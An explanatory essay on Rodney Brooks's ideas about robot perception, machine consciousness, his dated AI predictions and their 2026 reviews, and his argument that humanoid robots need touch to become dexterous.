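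These results are dated. AlexNet's first guess was wrong for 43 percent of ordinary test photographs, and some of the weakness could be fixed even then. When the researchers retrained the network with an extra class for fooling images, its median confidence in newly bred images fell from 88 to 12 percent. The same retraining didn't help a smaller network that read handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds.

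Brooks predicted that robots would be subject to optical illusions very different from ours. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that had fooled a computer and asked them to guess which of several labels it had picked. People did much better than chance, which suggests that they can see some of what the network responds to. But in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data, ran further experiments, and found that the agreement was much weaker than it had seemed and depended on which images the experimenters chose. People can also guess that a computer labelled an image "baseball" without seeing a baseball in it themselves.

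For years, networks that classified images better also better predicted activity in the visual areas of primate brains. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this trend has reversed as networks have reached or passed human accuracy, perhaps because they now rely on different features of the image. Their argument supports Brooks's broader point that a robot may see differently from us, even if the images he chose no longer fool the best networks.

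### Do builders have complete access?

Brooks claims that builders have, in theory, complete access to a robot's Merkwelt. This claim works well for the early Roomba, whose sensors trigger its behaviours directly, without the robot first interpreting the signals.

It works less well if the robot draws on other companies' devices. The builder of a robot that receives alerts from a smart speaker may not know what the speaker's microphone picked up or what its maker's software discarded. An owner would have even more trouble working out what the robot can learn about the household.

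A trained network creates a different problem, because people can inspect everything in it and still not know how it works. Todt and colleagues could record all 740 numbers in each WiFi report and follow them through their program, but they couldn't tell what the network was using to identify people. To check whether it was picking up something about each recording session instead of the person's walk, they gave it recordings of the empty room made just before people came in. Its two best guesses included the right person only about 2 percent of the time, so it had not simply learned the sessions. The researchers had also expected a richer form of WiFi data to work better than the compressed reports, but it did worse, at 82 percent, and they could only suggest reasons.

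They were in much the same position as the biologists who tested octopuses with squares. They knew the inputs and outputs but needed experiments to find out what happened in between. Brooks concedes this lack of transparency and expects that we will soon be "sliding back to having to worry about the complete Umwelt". His contrast between robots and animals is therefore strongest for robots that do not learn.

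Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the signals inside a network stand for, has narrowed this gap. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text. They found a unit that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and pictures of Spider-Man. This suggested that writing might override what an image showed, and when they stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, but believed they had found only a small part of what it had learned. Engineers can sometimes predict a network's mistakes by looking inside it, but they can't yet list everything it responds to, as they could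 for the Roomba.

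## How does the essay fit Brooks's doubts about machine minds and AI hype?

Engineers may not know everything a trained network responds to, but Brooks didn't take this as a sign that it has experiences. In the 2017 essay, he was "pretty sure" that no robot or AI system had even a rudimentary form of consciousness, though he thought robots would probably have some kind of subjective experience in the longer term. In much of his later writing on AI, he similarly expects machines to get much better eventually but thinks the people selling them are wrong about when.

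### Why he expected no conscious robots soon

Brooks thinks consciousness emerges from the way an animal's body and nervous system fit together. He rejects the idea that it is a basic ingredient of the universe, like mass or energy. Basic ingredients act on one another, he argues, but outside films nobody has seen a mind directly move anything beyond its own body. This is a brief argument for such a long-debated question. His own view leaves room for conscious machines, since a machine's parts might also fit together in the right way.

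Brooks gave two reasons why there was no funding for conscious machines. Nobody had made a solid case that consciousness would improve a robot's performance, though he suspected it might be a big breakthrough, and nobody knew how to make a machine conscious. The few interested researchers had no common definition or purpose.

Brooks wrote that consciousness "won't just happen by itself" and compared the problem with SLAM, the mapping method in newer Roombas. Real progress on SLAM began when hundreds of researchers around the world took up the same clearly defined problem, which they worked on for almost 20 years.

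The comparison with robot mapping probably makes consciousness look easier than it is. A researcher can check a robot's map against the building, but nobody has an equivalent check for experience, so hiring hundreds of people wouldn't give them a common problem to solve.

Consciousness may also appear without anyone working on it. Brooks points out that intelligence evolved at least twice from a simple flatworm, once in our own line and once in the octopus's. Nobody was working on that, though evolution had some 600 million years. Trained networks also develop features that nobody designed, such as the unit in CLIP that responded to both spiders and Spider-Man. If experience emerges from the way a system fits together, it might emerge in a machine that engineers were building for something else. Brooks's count of researchers is from 2017, and even a current count wouldn't rule this out.

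### Predictions with dates

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions running to 2050, when he would be 95. He dated them so that people could hold him to them, and based the dates on how much of each technology already existed. Electric cars were fairly safe to predict because manufacturers had a century of experience with brakes, seats and windscreen wipers. If nobody had shown something working even in a laboratory, he assumed it was a long way off.

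He reviewed the list twice in 2026. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, thought that it had held up pretty well, but that he had been a little too optimistic overall. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven more predictions in July, before their dates had arrived. These are the ones closest to the subject of his essay:

| Prediction | Date he gave in 2018 | His view in 2026 |
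|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Right about the timing, but he had no idea it would be language models |
| A conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context | Laboratory version no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | "I was too optimistic" |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory version no earlier than 2026, affordable product no earlier than 2035 | No demonstration yet |
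| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, and really much further away |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans | Not before 2050 | Open |

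Brooks uses "ongoing existence" to mean that no day repeats another. He thought every day was a repeat for all AI systems in 2018. An ongoing existence is close to the memory for episodes that he found the Roomba lacked. The robot he compares to a dog only has to *seem* intelligent and faithful, so an observer could judge it without deciding whether it feels anything. The one he compares to a six-year-old is harder to judge, because it must have "any real idea about its own existence", and he doesn't say how anyone would tell a real idea from a programmed one.

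Brooks's scoring also needs some care, because a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. Such a prediction fails only if AI moves faster than he expected, so it can't show that he expected too much. He did give a specific year for deployment of the conversational agent, and he admits that prediction was wrong. In January 2026 he wrote that language models would still need some form of episodic memory to do what he had in mind.

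Brooks is also a little generous to himself about language models. He had predicted something beyond deep learning, but language models are deep-learning networks with many more layers, as he explains in the same review. Still, he was right about the year and right that the key paper, Google's "Attention Is All You Need" (June 2017), already existed.

### Why touch matters

In September 2025 Brooks returned to the question of what a robot can sense, to attack the enthusiasm for humanoid robots. Companies such as Tesla and Figure want to build humanoids that can take over manual jobs without changes to the workplace. The companies film people's hands to teach the robots dexterity. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up, and a network learns to copy the movements.

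In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that cameras miss most of what matters for dexterity. He called the idea that humanoid robots would match people at manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking", a phrase Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) later repeated in Fortune.

The companies are relying on end-to-end learning, in which one system learns to turn input data into the desired output without hand-written steps. This has worked very well for speech, images and text. Brooks argued that in all three cases engineers had first prepared the input with human senses or human language in mind.

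A speech-processing program typically samples sound 16,000 times a second and boosts the high frequencies, which carry the consonants. It then cuts the signal into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequency bands. Much of this method came from telephone engineers, who had worked out how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it.

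A camera delivers an image as a long stream of numbers. Software arranges them in a grid that keeps neighbouring points together, much as the nerve fibres from the eye do. The first layers of the network detect the same small patterns everywhere in the image, so a cat in the corner is treated the same as a cat in the middle. The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima based this design on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.

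A program splits text into pieces called tokens, of which there are about 50,000 kinds, and converts each token into a list of numbers. In GPT-3, each list had 12,288 numbers, and tokens that people use in similar ways got similar lists.

People have long recorded sounds and pictures, and have been writing for much longer, but nobody has worked out how to record what a hand feels and play it back to someone else. Brooks thinks trying to teach dexterity without a way to record touch is "probably dumb" and an expensive mistake.

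Brooks's argument is weakest for text. As he acknowledges, programs learn both the tokens and their lists of numbers from examples, so engineers contributed less to text than to speech. But people had already recorded language as text before engineers worked with it, and no equivalent record exists for touch.

Brooks cites research by Roland Johansson at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much a hand feels. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In one of Johansson's videos, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long.

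In a comment on the essay, a roboticist who signed himself Oliver agreed with Brooks about humanoids but did not think the video proved the point. He argued that the woman had used her fingertips all her life, yet took only about 20 seconds to find a way of managing without them. He thought that with practice she would do about as well as before. His own group had built a soft robot hand that handled objects for long periods without sensors, because its material adapted to their shape.

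Another reader objected that a robot could make up for missing touch with infrared, radio, ultrasound or other sensors. Brooks answered that he had nothing against these and was only saying that ordinary colour cameras, which Tesla and Figure were relying on, would not be enough. This claim is much narrower than saying that robots need a human sense of touch, and it fits better with his 2017 essay, where he expected robots to get by with senses that people lack.

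A third reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity in videos is very different from other people's. He added that people need touch to reach into a bag and pull out the right object without looking. The humanoid companies have promised robots that can do everything people do with their hands, so he can hold them to that standard.

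Brooks's 2026 reviews partly support both him and Oliver. In January, Brooks reported that progress on hands with jointed fingers had been very slow, and that whenever companies showed humanoids handling objects in person, someone was operating them remotely. But suction grippers had become much better at picking things out of jumbled piles. A suction cup changes shape to fit whatever it grabs, so the robot mostly has to choose where to place the cup, and Brooks thinks robots may be able to learn this from images alone. A robot can evidently do useful work with little sense of touch if its gripper is sufficiently soft and its task sufficiently narrow.

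In June, Nautilus's *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) described a similar problem in laboratories, where AI can design molecules that a chemist never would but robots struggle to hold a pipette. In July, Brooks wrote that he still had not seen a robot that could cope with the steps and clutter of an ordinary home.

Brooks has a commercial interest in the debate over humanoids. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers with wheels when humanoids will take over most jobs in two years. But he also has more experience with humanoids than most of the people he disagrees with. He started building them in 1992 and later sold thousands, without legs, to factories and laboratories.

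### Does a machine need a body first?

In his papers on layered control, Brooks told researchers to get movement and perception right before worrying about language and logic. A reply by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh appeared in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence* as "Intelligence without Representation." In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), Kirsh took Brooks to be claiming that about 97 percent of what people do requires no concepts.

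Kirsh thought a robot could do a surprising amount without them. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle doesn't have to plan ahead, because the gap and the pieces contain all the information they need, and they can try a piece to see where it doesn't fit. But this only works when the right move depends on what is in front of you. To make tea for guests, you have to know how many are coming, whether there are enough cups, and whether everything will stay on the tray on the way to the parlour.

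For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to recognise a feature that different things share and to combine it with other ideas. If you have the concept of red, you can think of a red apple or red paint. He pointed out that a robot that finds drink cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny curve has learned nothing about coffee cups. He concluded that any plausible household robot would need symbolic representations at least some of the time.

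Even the Roomba now keeps a map, which brings it somewhat closer to Kirsh's position. Brooks moves further towards that position in his dexterity essay, where he criticises researchers for training robots to go straight from current sensor readings to an action. His own early robots worked in roughly this way. He now suspects that people handling objects follow some kind of plan and use touch to adjust it.

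Language models are a bigger problem for Brooks. Around the time he was starting Robust AI, MIT Technology Review reported that he still insisted machines would not become truly intelligent agents unless they physically engaged with the world. Language models then became fluent while engaging only with text. Many researchers had expected that a machine would have to connect words to things before it could use the words properly. Brooks admits that the results exceeded everyone's expectations, and that such changes were "head spinning for most researchers, including me".

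Brooks's view was wrong about language as advice on what to build first, because a machine could learn language without first having a body. One could say in his defence that people with bodies wrote the text it learned from, but that would only mean that the writers needed bodies.

Kirsh's argument holds up rather better. He argued that human abilities grew rapidly once people could store facts, rules and strategies in language and pass them on. Language models learn from that store. He even allowed that a system might have concepts without containing anything we would recognise as symbols.

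Brooks still has complaints about language models. When he first used ChatGPT, for help with a compiler, it gave him detailed instructions for calling functions in Apple's software that did not exist. But he also writes that newer coding assistants no longer cause programmers this sort of trouble, so his experience is weak evidence about what current models can do.

The other half of his old view has held up better, because skill with language has not brought skill with objects. A reader of the dexterity essay asked whether enough video might make robots dexterous, as enough text had made machines good at language. The reader doubted it, because no collection of dexterity data compares to the text on the internet and mistakes in the physical world do more damage.

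Brooks adds a distinction he first drew in 1991. A machine is "situated" if it responds to the here and now, and "embodied" if it has a body whose actions immediately affect what it senses. A robot face that holds a sensible conversation is situated but hardly embodied, while a robot that rights itself when thrown into the air is embodied but not situated. He thinks today's training methods treat a humanoid like software because they ignore its weight and the forces on it.

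None of this settles whether a language model could be conscious. Brooks traced consciousness in animals to the body as well as the nervous system, but he doesn't seem to have thought a body was necessary. In 2017 he mentioned "conscious AI systems in a box" as something people could in principle try to build.

### Running out of steam

By November 2026 Brooks was no longer disputing how well machine learning worked. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, he wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning were having "tremendous success after success", but used a history of steam power to argue that this might not last (Brooks, 2026).

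Steam engines began in 1712 as pumps for coal mines. More than fifty years later, a much more efficient design made them useful in factories, and further improvements put them into boats and trains. By about 1838, a steamship could carry enough coal to cross an ocean and still have room for a profitable cargo. The steam turbine followed in 1884, and we still use it to generate most of our electricity. But around 1900, steam stopped being the best answer to new problems. It lost out to petrol in cars and never suited aeroplanes.

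Brooks thinks machine learning may go the same way, and that researchers should start on its successors now because new technologies take decades to become practical. In January, he had pointed out that today's networks still use a model of the neuron from between 1943 and 1960. He expected that by 2036 there would be several candidates to replace it, but no clear winner.

This is a much safer claim than the ones he made in 2018. He says he doesn't know when machine learning will run out or how far it can go. Steam kept transforming the world for almost 200 years, so someone who expects many more decades of progress from neural networks could accept the whole comparison.
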